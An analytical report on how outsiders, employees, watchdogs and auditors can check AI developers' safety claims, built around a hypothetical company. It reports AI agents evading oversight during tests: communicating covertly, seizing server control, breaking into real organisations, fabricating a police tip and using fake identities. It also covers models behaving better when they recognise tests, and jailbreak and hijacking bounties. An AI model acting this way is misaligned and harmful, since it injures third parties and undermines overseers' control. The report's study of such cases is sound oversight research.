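Collecting more incident reports or users' screenshots won't give a failure rate without a count of how often people used the systems. *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) names self-driving cars as the exception, since regulators can divide crashes by miles driven.

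Larkfield could estimate its reporting rate as the drug researchers did. Its staff could review 10,000 random conversations for a fairly common fault and check how many of the affected users had complained. They would then have to assume that users who encounter a rare fault are about as likely to report it as users who encounter a common one.

### Sorting 10,000 reports

Users also report things that aren't failures. If they wrongly report one in every 10,000 conversations that had no failure, Larkfield's 100 million conversations would produce about 10,000 false reports alongside the one genuine report of a lethal dose.

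Real collections of reports contain a larger share of genuine ones. Shaffer Shane and colleagues used an AI model to screen posts from X, and it let through 183,420 that might describe an incident. A second model rated 895 of these as credible, and removing duplicates left the 698 incidents. At that rate, 10,000 reports would include 49 credible ones, describing 38 separate incidents. The first filter was designed to keep doubtful posts, so a larger share of the reports in a company's complaints inbox might be credible.

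Curl is a widely used open-source program for transferring data. By July 2025, about 5 per cent of the security reports its maintainers had received that year had turned out to describe real vulnerabilities, according to Daniel Stenberg's *Death by a thousand slops* (2025). Checking each report took three or four people between half an hour and three hours each. If three people spent half an hour on each report, checking 10,000 reports would take 15,000 hours, or nearly nine years of full-time work for one person. At 5 per cent, 500 of those reports would be genuine, so finding each one would take 30 hours. In Larkfield's case, the same 15,000 hours of checking would find one lethal dose.

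Curl closed its bounty programme in February 2026 because of junk reports, but the reports then improved. According to Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), the share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities is back to 15 or 16 per cent, which cuts sorting time to about ten hours per vulnerability. Almost every report now involves AI. With the higher confirmed share and about twice as many reports as in 2025, the maintainers have roughly six times as many real flaws to deal with. They paused vulnerability reporting over the summer to recover.

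A report can also be useful even if the problem it describes isn't a vulnerability. In one batch of 45 AI-generated findings, Stenberg's team confirmed five vulnerabilities, and another 36 findings were ordinary bugs.

AI can do much of the sorting too. On a set of 52 posts, the model that scored the X reports agreed with the human consensus slightly better than the two human reviewers agreed with each other. But any filter that discards a tenth of genuine reports lowers the effective reporting rate by a tenth. If Larkfield can expect only one genuine report, the filter may discard it.

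### Tests that aren't independent

Test prompts often come in families of many versions of the same request. Kaur corrects for this by dividing the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in a family and ρ measures how closely their results agree. With 25 prompts to a family and a ρ of 0.1, a test of 5,000 prompts provides about as much information as 1,470 independent ones. If the test finds no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from roughly 1 in 1,700 to 1 in 490, though Kaur treats this as an approximation. An expert who makes 100 attempts, adapting each to the last, has run only one independent trial of her method.

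Users' failures can cluster as well. Suppose all 100 lethal doses occur in one pharmacy's app, where there is a 1 per cent chance that customers can find the report button. If they can, all 100 complain, and otherwise nobody does. Larkfield still receives one report on average, but its chance of receiving any is 1 per cent instead of 63 per cent.

For an AI agent that acts in several steps, the risk also depends on what happens after a failed attempt. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers a dangerous task with four steps, where testers start the agent ten times at each step and it fails every time. If every failure in real use sends the agent back to the beginning, these results put its chance of finishing the task below 1 per cent over 169 attempts at individual steps. If the agent keeps its progress, the same limit holds for only ten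 attempts. Both figures have 97.5 per cent confidence and assume that the agent is no more likely to succeed in real use than in the tests.

Multiplying an agent's average success rates on separate steps can understate its chance of passing them all. Suppose an agent has a useful password in one run out of ten, and passes every step in those runs but none in the others. Separate tests would show a 10 per cent success rate at each step, and multiplying the rates for two steps would suggest a 1 per cent chance of passing both. The true chance is 10 per cent, because the agent passes both steps in the same runs.

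### Harm that users or testers don't see

If users can't notice a failure, they won't report it, so a lack of reports puts no upper limit on how often it happens. Their ratings may even be misleading. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined conversations in which an AI assistant might distort users' beliefs, values or actions. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for such distortion received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than conversations in general, as did those in which users appeared to have adopted a false belief because of the assistant.

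Testers have a similar problem if a model recognises tests and behaves better during them. Suppose Larkfield's model recognises nine tests in ten and always behaves well in those. Only about 3,000 of 30,000 clean tests would be evidence about real use, and the bound would rise from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. Testers can't make this correction without knowing how many tests the model recognised. Kaur recommends trying the procedure on a reference model known to have the dangerous ability, to see how often the testers can bring it out. This trial would still overstate the procedure's power if the reference model didn't hide its ability and Larkfield's did.

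More realistic tests may help. In *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity*, Krakovna, Lindner and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini models coding tasks in Google's research code, with opportunities to pursue hidden goals. The models seldom showed signs of recognising the test and did not scheme unless the prompts encouraged independent action or gave them a hidden goal. An outside auditor would need access to Larkfield's code and tools to build tests like these.

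## Employees, affected outsiders and watchdog groups

If Larkfield skips a safety test, its product looks the same, but the engineer who should have run the test knows. A single dated email in which a manager approves a release while the tests are still running would disprove claim B, that every model passed its tests before use. The engineer can't prove the claim, though, because she sees only her own team's models.

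An employee who knows that staff skipped a model's tests could be especially useful to an auditor. An auditor who examines only a sample of models can easily miss the few with skipped tests. If the employee names one, the auditor doesn't have to search for it and can check its record rather than take her word for it.

### What OpenAI's staff saw

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that some OpenAI employees had complained that the company squeezed safety tests of GPT-4o, then its newest model, into about a week to meet a launch date. They also said it had planned the launch party before anyone knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI replied that it hadn't cut corners, but admitted that the launch had been stressful for staff. A member of the testing team said that they had finished the tests in time, but that this wasn't the best way to do them.

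All of these accounts could be true. If OpenAI had made a promise like claim B, the employees' complaints wouldn't have disproved it, because even a rushed test would have met it. Whether a week was long enough is a matter of judgement, and readers had neither the test logs nor the names of the people complaining.

Employees can also see a warning sign without recognising it. According to OpenAI's technical report on the break-in at Hugging Face, an internal team noticed in late May 2026 that AI agents were leaving messages for one another on a shared server and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to a test of hacking ability but said it didn't need to stop. A week later the server crashed, and investigators found that agents had taken administrator control of it. The leaders responsible for incidents still didn't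 understand what the messages meant. Agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

OpenAI now accepts that some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response. An outside auditor who had interviewed the right team in June might have asked more questions. A whistleblowing channel probably wouldn't have helped, since nobody who saw the messages seems to have thought there was a scandal to report.

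### Reporting channels and legal protection

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has protected some whistleblowers since January 2026, and the Illinois act will do so from January 2027. New York's law has no whistleblower protections, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*.

Both laws protect "covered employees", meaning those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Such an employee may report a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The developer may not punish the employee for a protected report or use a contract to prevent one.

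In Illinois, covered employees can call the attorney general's Workplace Rights Hotline. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports, update the person who made the report every month, and inform officers and directors not implicated in it every quarter. California's SB 53 requires a very similar channel, although Davis Wright Tremaine describes the Illinois rules as going beyond California's approach.

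These protections are narrow. Larkfield's safety engineer would be covered, but a billing programmer who came across the same email probably wouldn't be, nor would a contractor. An employee who revealed that the chatbot occasionally recommends a lethal dose would be describing a danger to one person at a time, which is unlikely to count as catastrophic. Older whistleblower laws might still help.

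Illinois protects whistleblowers a year before it requires developers to publish and follow a safety framework. During 2027, skipping a test in the framework may not violate the Illinois act, so an employee who reported the skipped test might also have to show a catastrophic danger.

### Why employees stay quiet

Staff may fear for their jobs even where the law protects them, because in a small team managers can often guess who complained. Contracts have also discouraged criticism. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign a promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. One researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused to sign even though he expected it to cost him most of his family's wealth. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said he was embarrassed, that he hadn't known about the provision and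 that the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares. OpenAI then released former employees from the promise.

The agreement also forbade people to mention that it existed. An auditor who had interviewed former staff a year earlier might have heard few complaints and taken this as a good sign.

Owning shares discourages employees from criticizing the company even without such an agreement. If an engineer owns $2 million of Larkfield's stock and expects a scandal to reduce the price by a tenth, she would expect to lose $200,000 by speaking up. Other employees may have reasons to exaggerate, for example if Larkfield dismissed them or they now work for a competitor. In either case, a document that others can check is better evidence than the employee's opinion.

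Silence from staff is weak evidence that nothing is wrong. Suppose 12 people know about a skipped test and each has a 5 per cent chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them reports it is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46 per cent. That chance would be lower if they all held shares and worked for the same intimidating manager.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

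People outside an AI company may have evidence of harm that its staff have missed. On 18 July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had told the model to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Claude's instructions ruled out logging in, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms. Claude wrote that it remembered seeing someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description.

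The tip was marked as spam in the site's records, and no investigator received it. Anthropic found it in its own test logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). That was 72 days after Claude sent it. The company told the police on 7 October and published its report on 9 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

The police had the tip all along, but an officer who read it would have had little reason to suspect that a machine had written it. The officer might have spent a day looking for the witness and then decided that the tip was a cruel joke. Anthropic had the log that explained the tip but took more than two months to find it. If test agents had to identify themselves and their developer in everything they submitted, recipients would at least know whom to contact.

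The two sides also disagreed about how much the incident mattered. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the tip and similar cases as having had "minimal real-world impact". The police replied that unsolved cases involve real victims and grieving families. The same kind of disagreement weakens Larkfield's claim C, that it reported every serious incident within 72 hours, because Larkfield decides which incidents are serious. It could wait nine days to tell the police about a false murder tip and the claim would still be true, as long as it didn't count the tip as serious.

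Illinois will let members of the public report critical safety incidents to a state agency. But the act's definition of these incidents requires death, injury or catastrophic harm, except when a model deceives its own developer to escape control, so a false tip to the police wouldn't qualify.

### Who noticed the intrusions first

During tests in 2026, models from several developers targeted real organisations' computer systems. In most cases, the targeted organisation was not the first to work out what had happened.

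| What happened | When | Who noticed first | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | The victim | Its security monitoring, by 16 July |
| Claude models broke into three organisations | From April | The developer | A search of old test transcripts, 23–24 July |
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 broke into another system | January | The developer | A further search of transcripts in August |
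| Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol targeted people and organisations during a UK government test | 25–28 July | The tester | Its security monitoring, 28 July |
| Gemini broke into three companies | May | Not publicly known | The testing company says developers knew by late July |

Hugging Face was unusually well prepared. Its software uses AI to detect suspicious activity, and the company reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. But Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said that the company didn't know which model was responsible. The safeguards on commercial AI models also blocked its investigators' requests when they contained the attacker's commands, so the investigators used a downloadable Chinese model instead.

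OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later an alert led OpenAI to investigate its own agents, and on 20 July it found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials because of the break-in. To be confident that this was the same incident, the companies needed to compare what Hugging Face knew about the intruder's actions with what OpenAI knew its agents had taken.

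The organisations that Claude broke into were less alert. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that the company managed to reach two of the three, and neither had noticed. Anthropic found the break-ins by searching 141,006 test runs, a search it began two days after OpenAI made its own incident public. In a letter to Anthropic, the congressman Greg Casar (2026) complained that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the break-ins. That may be too harsh, but the timing supports him, since Anthropic looked only after Hugging Face and OpenAI had gone public.

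Casar also asked whether Anthropic could now confirm that there had been only three incidents. A week later the company disclosed a fourth. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company's first search had left out some transcripts, which staff found while collecting material for METR. METR's review was therefore useful before METR had read anything. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude read the 9.2 million that looked most relevant. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. That is reassuring, but a Claude model checking other Claude models may share their blind spots.

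In the British case, the AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well models could hack when its monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent had created fake identities to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project. The volunteer refused. He didn't need to know that the code came from a government test to see that something was wrong with it, so outsiders can stop an attack this way without knowing who is behind it.

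We know least about Google's case. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Google confirmed the break-ins in September, after the Wall Street Journal found out about them. The testing company, Irregular, had also run the tests in which Claude broke into other organisations. Anthropic told Irregular about those break-ins on 27 July, and Irregular says the relevant developers heard about the problem in late July. Anthropic's search may therefore also have led to the discovery of Gemini's break-ins, though this is a guess from the dates.

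The table can't include intrusions that nobody noticed, and those are more likely to have hit organisations with weak security. Developers have the transcripts, so they would probably find more intrusions by searching them regularly, with someone outside checking that no transcripts are missing, than by waiting for victims to complain.

### Grading companies from the outside

Watchdog groups usually lack access to the logs of developers or victims, but they can read what companies publish or test the products. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against the risks of advanced AI, relies mostly on what companies publish for its AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, its staff collected evidence from public documents and a questionnaire to the companies. A panel of eight outside experts then graded eight developers on 35 indicators in six areas: risk assessment,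 current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing.

Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+, Google DeepMind received a C, and the other five companies received grades in the D range. No company got more than a D for existential safety, which concerns plans for controlling AI systems more capable than people. The grades are a year old, so they're a poor guide to how the companies behave today.

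An index of this kind can establish whether a company has published a document. For example, the July 2025 edition reported that only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy. The index is much worse at establishing whether staff follow what a company publishes. If Larkfield published an excellent framework and ignored it, the panel would probably give it a better grade than a company that tested carefully and published little. Some companies also didn't return the questionnaire, so reviewers have to decide how much to count missing information against them. Penalizing them isn't unreasonable, since companies would otherwise gain by staying silent, but it means a low grade can reflect poor safety or just poor disclosure.

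The institute also chooses the indicators and the reviewers, and it has strong views about how dangerous the technology is. Publishing the evidence behind each grade helps, because readers who disagree with the panel can look at the same documents.

### A test of chatbots on voting

A watchdog that tests a product can find things the company hasn't published. Suppose a non-profit asks several chatbots how to vote in an election, and a fifth of the answers from Larkfield's chatbot are wrong or out of date.

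Larkfield might object that the group tested the chatbot through the API instead of the app, so some safeguards may have been inactive. This would be a fair point, because a voter using the app may get a different answer than a program calling the model directly would. The group could respond by asking the same questions in the app. If about a fifth of those answers were wrong too, Larkfield couldn't use this objection to defend its score.

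The chatbot's answers about deadlines would be easy to check, since election offices publish the correct ones. Whether a chatbot is "politically fair" would be much harder to settle. The figure of one in five would apply only to the group's questions, though, and ordinary voters might ask easier ones. To let others check the result, the group would need to publish every question and answer, with the date and interface used for each.

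### A statement with a thousand signatures

A watchdog group could also collect signatures instead of testing. Suppose 1,000 people, some of them well-known scientists, sign a statement that Larkfield is not a safe company because it has dropped a promise to pause development if its models became too dangerous.

Signatures would show how many people share a judgement about Larkfield. People can sign without inspecting the company's records, testing its models against agreed criteria or defining how safe a company has to be. Readers could check part of the case by comparing Larkfield's old promises with its new ones. But more signatures wouldn't settle whether Larkfield was right to carry on. A reader could accept all the facts and still think it was, because a less careful company might otherwise take the lead.

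The statement would also be consistent with a scorecard that ranked Larkfield first, because the best of eight companies can still be unsafe and a C+ is a mediocre grade.

### The Fair Food Program

Employees, outsiders and watchdogs often find faults they can't make anyone fix. Farm workers in Florida solved this problem by getting their employers' customers to impose penalties. The Coalition of Immokalee Workers, a group of mostly immigrant tomato pickers, set up the Fair Food Program after years of protests and boycotts against fast-food chains. By 2011 the program covered about 90 per cent of Florida's tomato industry.

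The workers helped write the rules, including one on how full a picker's bucket has to be. Supervisors used to demand that pickers heap tomatoes above the rim for no extra pay. An outside expert could easily have missed this practice, which anyone who had picked tomatoes knew about.

A separate body, the Fair Food Standards Council, inspects the farms and runs a 24-hour telephone line for workers. Its auditors aim to interview at least half of the workers on each farm. If 10 of 200 workers know that a supervisor harasses women, an auditor who interviews ten workers at random has about a 59 per cent chance of missing everyone who knows. With 100 interviews, the chance is less than one in 1,000. Witnesses must still be willing to talk, so the programme treats retaliation as a violation in its own right.

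Fourteen large buyers, including McDonald's and Walmart, have agreed to pay a small premium on tomatoes and to stop buying from any farm that the council suspends. The council suspends farms for using forced labour or for refusing to dismiss a supervisor who has committed sexual assault. In its first decade, the programme handled well over 2,000 complaints, and buyers paid more than $30 million in premiums, most of which went to workers as a bonus.

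Those figures come from the programme itself, and they don't establish how much abuse it prevented. No researcher assigned farms to it at random, and a large number of complaints could mean that conditions are bad or that workers trust the telephone line. But prosecutors had brought several slavery cases involving Florida farm workers before the programme began, so the industry had plenty of room to improve. The threat of suspension is also limited, because a suspended farm can still sell to companies that never joined, such as the burger chain Wendy's.

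For AI, large business customers and government agencies could take the buyers' role. A group of hospitals that uses Larkfield's chatbot could require in its contracts that Larkfield let an outside body investigate complaints from nurses, patients and Larkfield's own staff. The contracts could also say that the hospitals will stop paying if Larkfield ignores the findings. Cloud computing companies might have even more power over a developer, but several also invest in developers and would lose money by punishing them.

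McDonald's can buy similar tomatoes from another farm the next day, but a hospital that has built its records system around Larkfield's model might need months to replace it. Larkfield would know this, so the hospitals would probably put more pressure on it by threatening a smaller penalty they were prepared to use, such as withholding a tenth of each month's payment, than by threatening to leave.

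## What happens after a fault is reported

The hospitals could withhold a payment over an unrepaired fault only if they knew that Larkfield hadn't repaired it, which outsiders seldom know. Suppose the nurse tells Larkfield she found that its chatbot sometimes approved a dangerous dose when the question contained a local brand name. Patients are no safer until someone at Larkfield reads her report, reproduces the fault, decides how serious it is and repairs it. Somebody should then test the repair and tell the other people who rely on the model.

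### From the inbox to the retest

The nurse first needs somewhere to send her report. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies with substantial AI products. They found that 36 per cent had no public channel for reporting vulnerabilities, and only 18 per cent mentioned problems specific to AI. Those that did almost always accepted reports of unauthorised access to data, but they accepted harmful output in only 10 of 22 mentions, jailbreaks in 3 of 11 and hallucinations in 1 of 7. The nurse's report would therefore be out of scope at many companies, even though the same study found that most public AI incidents concern harmful content.

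Companies have some decent reasons for these exclusions. Several say such faults are hard to reproduce or have no direct fix, and Google points out that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session. Most reports may also be false alarms. But a wrong dose can harm someone even if security engineers wouldn't call it a vulnerability.

Next, a Larkfield engineer tries to reproduce the failure. The chatbot approved the dose in three of the nurse's ten attempts. If that is the true rate, an engineer who tries five times has about a 17 per cent chance of seeing only safe answers and closing the report. The engineer may also be testing a different version. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 reporting systems and found that most had no standard field for anything beyond the model's name. Developers told the researchers that they also need the version, the user's location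 and whether the person used the app, the API or another company's product.

Larkfield then decides how serious the fault is. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) explains why this is harder for AI than for ordinary software. Everyone expects a spam filter to miss some emails, so a report of one missed email is nearly useless, while a simple recipe for getting any email past the filter is valuable. A company can reject a valid report by saying the fault is within its system's normal error rate, and the finder can't check this without the company's data. A finder can also exaggerate a fault by picking out a few bad answers and presenting them as a pattern.

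A reported fault may still not be fixed. Piao and colleagues describe a research team that told several companies that attackers could target their language models with a single imperceptible change to a text's encoding. The team got little response, and most of the companies did not fix the problem at the time.

If Larkfield does act, the nurse can test the repair. Nine safe answers in a row would be fairly good evidence that it worked, since a chatbot that still failed three times in ten would produce such a run only about 4 per cent of the time. For a fault that appeared once in 100 attempts, she would need about 300 safe answers in a row. She should also vary the question, because Larkfield may have blocked her exact wording without fixing the chatbot's answers about other local brands. Users often can't see which version of a model they are using, as Cattell and colleagues note, so after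 a repair she may be unable to show that the fault ever existed.

Other verifiers lose track of a fault at different points.

| Who found the fault | When they are likely to lose sight of it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Affected outsider | Before reporting it | May not know which developer's system was involved, or that it was AI |
| User | After sending the report | Sees only the product, and may get no answer |
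| Rival developer | At the repair | Can't see what changed, and can retest only while it has access |
| Outside evaluator | When the contract ends | Loses access to staff and internal models |
| Accredited auditor | Between audits | May not learn of a failed repair until the next year |
| Employee | At disclosure | May watch a repair fail but be unable to say so in public |

### What companies did about 179 serious findings

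In the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, Casper, Singh and colleagues (2026) looked for public evidence that anyone acts on outside evaluators' findings. They drew 1,120 distinct findings from 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026.

Many of these called for no action. The researchers classed 211 as adverse because they were empirical findings about an identifiable model or developer and might pose a credible safety hazard by the standards of developers' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 also met preset criteria for significant risk. The researchers then looked for a company response to each one, counting only specific measures in proportion to the risk, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company also had to document the measure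 publicly and attribute it explicitly.

The researchers found no such response to 154 of the 179 findings, or 86 per cent. Governments did little better, as the researchers documented some uptake in policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one of those cases involved binding action.

The study's main limit is that it counts no response when a company repairs a fault privately, or announces a new safeguard without mentioning the finding that prompted it. If companies had privately repaired half of the 154 faults counted as having no response, they would have dealt with 102 of the 179 findings, or 57 per cent, but the study would still report no response to 86 per cent. The 86 per cent therefore shows how often an outsider searching the public record couldn't tell whether a company had acted on a serious finding, not how often companies ignored one. There had also been only a few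 months to respond to the most recent findings, and new laws usually take much longer.

Other errors could make the results look too favourable. A company can document a safeguard that doesn't work. In addition, the sample consists of published reports from organised evaluators. Companies have more reason to answer these than a complaint from an ordinary user, such as a nurse, so users' complaints may well fare worse.

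Casper and colleagues also compared AI evaluators with the bodies that oversee food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They conclude that formal rules on access, response, repair, verification and follow-up could make AI companies respond more consistently. That seems plausible, but counting responses can't test it.

### Coordinated disclosure

Software companies have used coordinated vulnerability disclosure to handle reported faults for about 30 years. The finder tells the maker privately, the maker gets a reasonable time to fix the fault, and the public hears about it afterwards. Cattell and colleagues want a version for AI that covers any "flaw", which they define as unexpected behaviour outside a model's stated intent and scope. A biased or dangerous answer could count as a flaw even if there was no security breach.

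This definition gives the developer a lot of power, since the developer writes the statement of intent and scope. Larkfield could state that its chatbot isn't for medical questions and dismiss the nurse's report. Cattell and colleagues therefore propose widening the scope to include common uses the developer did not foresee. An independent panel would settle disputes, and an automated process would help reproduce the fault. Organisers tried such a panel at the hacker conference DEF CON, where participants received a description of the model's scope and had to submit statistically valid reports. Longpre and colleagues think this showed the approach is feasible. It's less clear that a company would obey such a panel if the repair were expensive.

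A fault in one model often exists in others, but Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors. To alert several companies, the finder has to fill in a separate form for each, and the forms have between 7 and 53 fields. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends disclosure centres that would send reports to organisations subscribed to a subject. Meta could subscribe to reports about its Llama 3.3 model, for example, and a government agency to reports about cybersecurity.

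Longpre and colleagues have built a similar tool, also called FLARE-AI, after consulting 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The finder has to complete only six fields and can then send one report to many developers, agencies and databases. The tool gives special guidance on child sexual abuse material, because possessing or submitting the evidence can be illegal.

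FLARE-AI should make it easier to get a report to the right people, though its creators haven't yet measured whether it does. It can't make the recipients answer. It keeps no central copy of the reports, which protects finders and avoids creating a store of unrepaired faults that criminals could steal, but also means the tool can't show how many reports led to a repair.

### Which developers accept reports of safety faults

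The largest developers now accept reports of safety faults as well as security ones, but they mostly pay for deliberate attacks. OpenAI (2026) opened a public safety bounty in March. Its older security bounty had rewarded 409 vulnerabilities since April 2023, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The new programme covers AI agents that take harmful actions or that an attacker can hijack with hidden instructions. A hijacking must work at least half the time, so one that succeeded three times in ten would earn nothing, however many people used the agent.

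OpenAI excludes ordinary jailbreaks from the safety bounty. It may reward other faults case by case if they lead directly to harm and have a specific fix, so the nurse's report might qualify. OpenAI also has a private programme for jailbreaks that defeat its biological safeguards in general, and doubled that programme's top reward to $50,000 in July.

Anthropic excludes reports of harmful content, jailbreaks and hallucinations from its security bounty and asks people to email them to a separate address. It pays for some of these reports through its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, which covers universal jailbreaks, meaning techniques that work whatever the question. Google accepts three of its four categories of prompt attack in its reward programme and directs reports of content violations elsewhere, according to Longpre and colleagues. Piao and colleagues list Microsoft, Meta and Hugging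 Face among nine companies that actively encourage reports of AI vulnerabilities.

The nurse would probably end up with a general form or an email address, because she wasn't attacking anything. She might not know when to expect a reply. Among policies that mentioned AI problems, 65 per cent gave a timeline for responding, compared with 31 per cent of the others. Some companies promised only to reply as soon as possible.

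### Two complaints in New York

New York City's Local Law 144 is a useful test of what happens when enforcement relies on complaints. Since July 2023, the law has required employers in the city that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to commission and publish an audit of each tool for race and gender bias (*Null Compliance*, 2024). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law.

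DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller called that enforcement "ineffective" in an audit published in December 2025. The audit covered July 2023 to June 2025. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, an article by an IT services company, reports that the department received two complaints in that time.

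The small number of complaints is weak evidence that employers were obeying the law. A rejected applicant may not know that software scored her application, let alone that the employer never published an audit of it. She also has little to gain from complaining, since a bias audit won't get her the job. The department may also have lost some complaints. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that state auditors found it took in complaints inconsistently and kept incomplete records.

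Besides handling complaints, the department reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. State auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17. Several of the 17 may have come from one company, so the count doesn't show what share of employers broke the law. The gap still suggests that sending out inspectors isn't enough if they don't know what to look for. The state auditors acted much like the back-checkers in Gujarat. The department has promised to adopt most of their recommendations.

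Anyone who knows that an employer uses such a tool can check whether the audit has been published. If Larkfield skipped a safety test, nothing on a public website would show it, so a regulator that waited for complaints about claim B would probably receive even fewer.

### Deadlines, answers, retests and publication

A duty to answer would help most with reports that would otherwise get no response. Larkfield would have to confirm receipt within a few days, then accept or reject the report with reasons. California's SB 53 already requires large developers to send monthly updates to employees who use their internal reporting channels, and lawmakers could extend this to outside finders. Larkfield could still meet the duty to answer while rejecting every report, so finders would need somewhere to appeal, such as the panel that Cattell and colleagues propose.

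Deadlines are meant for faults that companies would otherwise leave unrepaired. Longpre and colleagues cite research that found public disclosure has greatly sped up companies' repairs of ordinary software. AI faults need different deadlines, because a company can change a filter in an afternoon but may need months to retrain a model. The deadlines could require Larkfield to restrict the dangerous feature at once and allow it longer for the full repair. The board committees that companies promised under the White House accord could keep a list of missed deadlines, but outsiders would need to see it too.

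Deadlines alone would encourage quick, superficial repairs, so the finder should have a right to retest. To do that, the nurse would need a label showing which version she was using, temporary access to the old version and permission to try other brand names. An outside evaluator's contract could include a return visit after the repair. If the fault involves dangerous knowledge, or the finder is a competitor, a neutral evaluator could retest instead.

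Publishing the fault would let other people learn from it and see whether the company had dealt with it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that outside evaluators publish detailed reports at least every quarter, and that developers be unable to block them. In one precedent, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR non-public information for its Frontier Risk Report but had no right to approve the text. However, METR left out some supporting context without marking each omission.

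Different people need different amounts of detail about a fault. Kalkar and colleagues would give the full findings to the company and to the body that oversees its evaluators, so that someone outside the company could hold the company accountable for the repair. A business that uses the model would receive the findings relevant to its product, without the developer's trade secrets. The public would be told the evaluation's result, scope and limitations. For a jailbreak that produces instructions for a poison, the public statement could give the report's date and the repair's status but leave out the method.

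If companies also had to credit the finding that led to each repair, researchers could repeat the study by Casper and colleagues without mistaking an unannounced repair for no repair. A regulator could go further by picking 30 reports a year at random and finding out what happened to each. It should pick them from the copies that finders filed with a disclosure centre, because Larkfield's own list might omit reports the company had lost.

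## Combining accredited audits with other checks

An accredited auditor can examine all three of Larkfield's claims, but no single verifier can settle them all. Refuting a claim means showing that it is false, and supporting one means giving good reason to believe it.

| Verifier | Claim A: the filter fails on fewer than 1 in 10,000 harmful requests | Claim B: every model passed its tests before use | Claim C: Larkfield reported every serious incident within 72 hours |
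|---|---|---|---|
| Accredited auditor | Can refute or support it with a large random test | Can refute it with one missing record, and support it if the list of models is complete | Can refute it from internal logs, but supports it only for incidents in those logs |
| Outside evaluator | Can refute or support it, if Larkfield allows enough tests | Usually nothing, because the contract covers only a few models | Usually nothing, unless it can read the logs |
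| Rival developer | Can refute it if the filter is far worse than claimed, but can't support it without a sample of real requests | Nothing, because it sees no internal records | Nothing, unless it was the victim |
| Users | Can refute it in an organised test that counts every attempt | Nothing, because the product looks the same either way | Can refute it with a dated record, but each user sees only a few incidents |
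| Employees | Can refute it if they see the filter's logs | Can refute it with one dated email, but see only their own team's models | Can refute it if they know when the company learned of an incident |
| Affected outsiders | Nothing, because one harmful answer doesn't give a rate | Nothing | Can refute it with a dated complaint |
| Watchdog groups | Can refute it by testing the product | Rarely anything, unless published dates contradict each other | Can refute it by comparing complaints with Larkfield's reports |

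Only an auditor, or an evaluator with similar access, can support a claim. Nearly everyone has some chance of refuting claim C, but almost nobody outside the company can refute claim B. A sensible combination therefore has the auditor gather evidence for a claim while the others try to refute it.

### Four ways to combine checks

Reports from users and staff can help decide what the auditor examines. A body that Larkfield doesn't control collects complaints, tips from employees and published test results, and groups those that describe the same fault. The auditor asks Larkfield for the test records related to the most serious groups, and the audit report lists the groups that the auditor didn't examine. Similarly, in the Fair Food Program, the council that inspects the farms also answers the workers' telephone line. This arrangement fails if Larkfield sorts the complaints itself or a competitor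 submits many false ones. It can also lead the auditor to miss faults that users can't see, so an auditor with time for 20 models might choose ten based on reports and ten at random.

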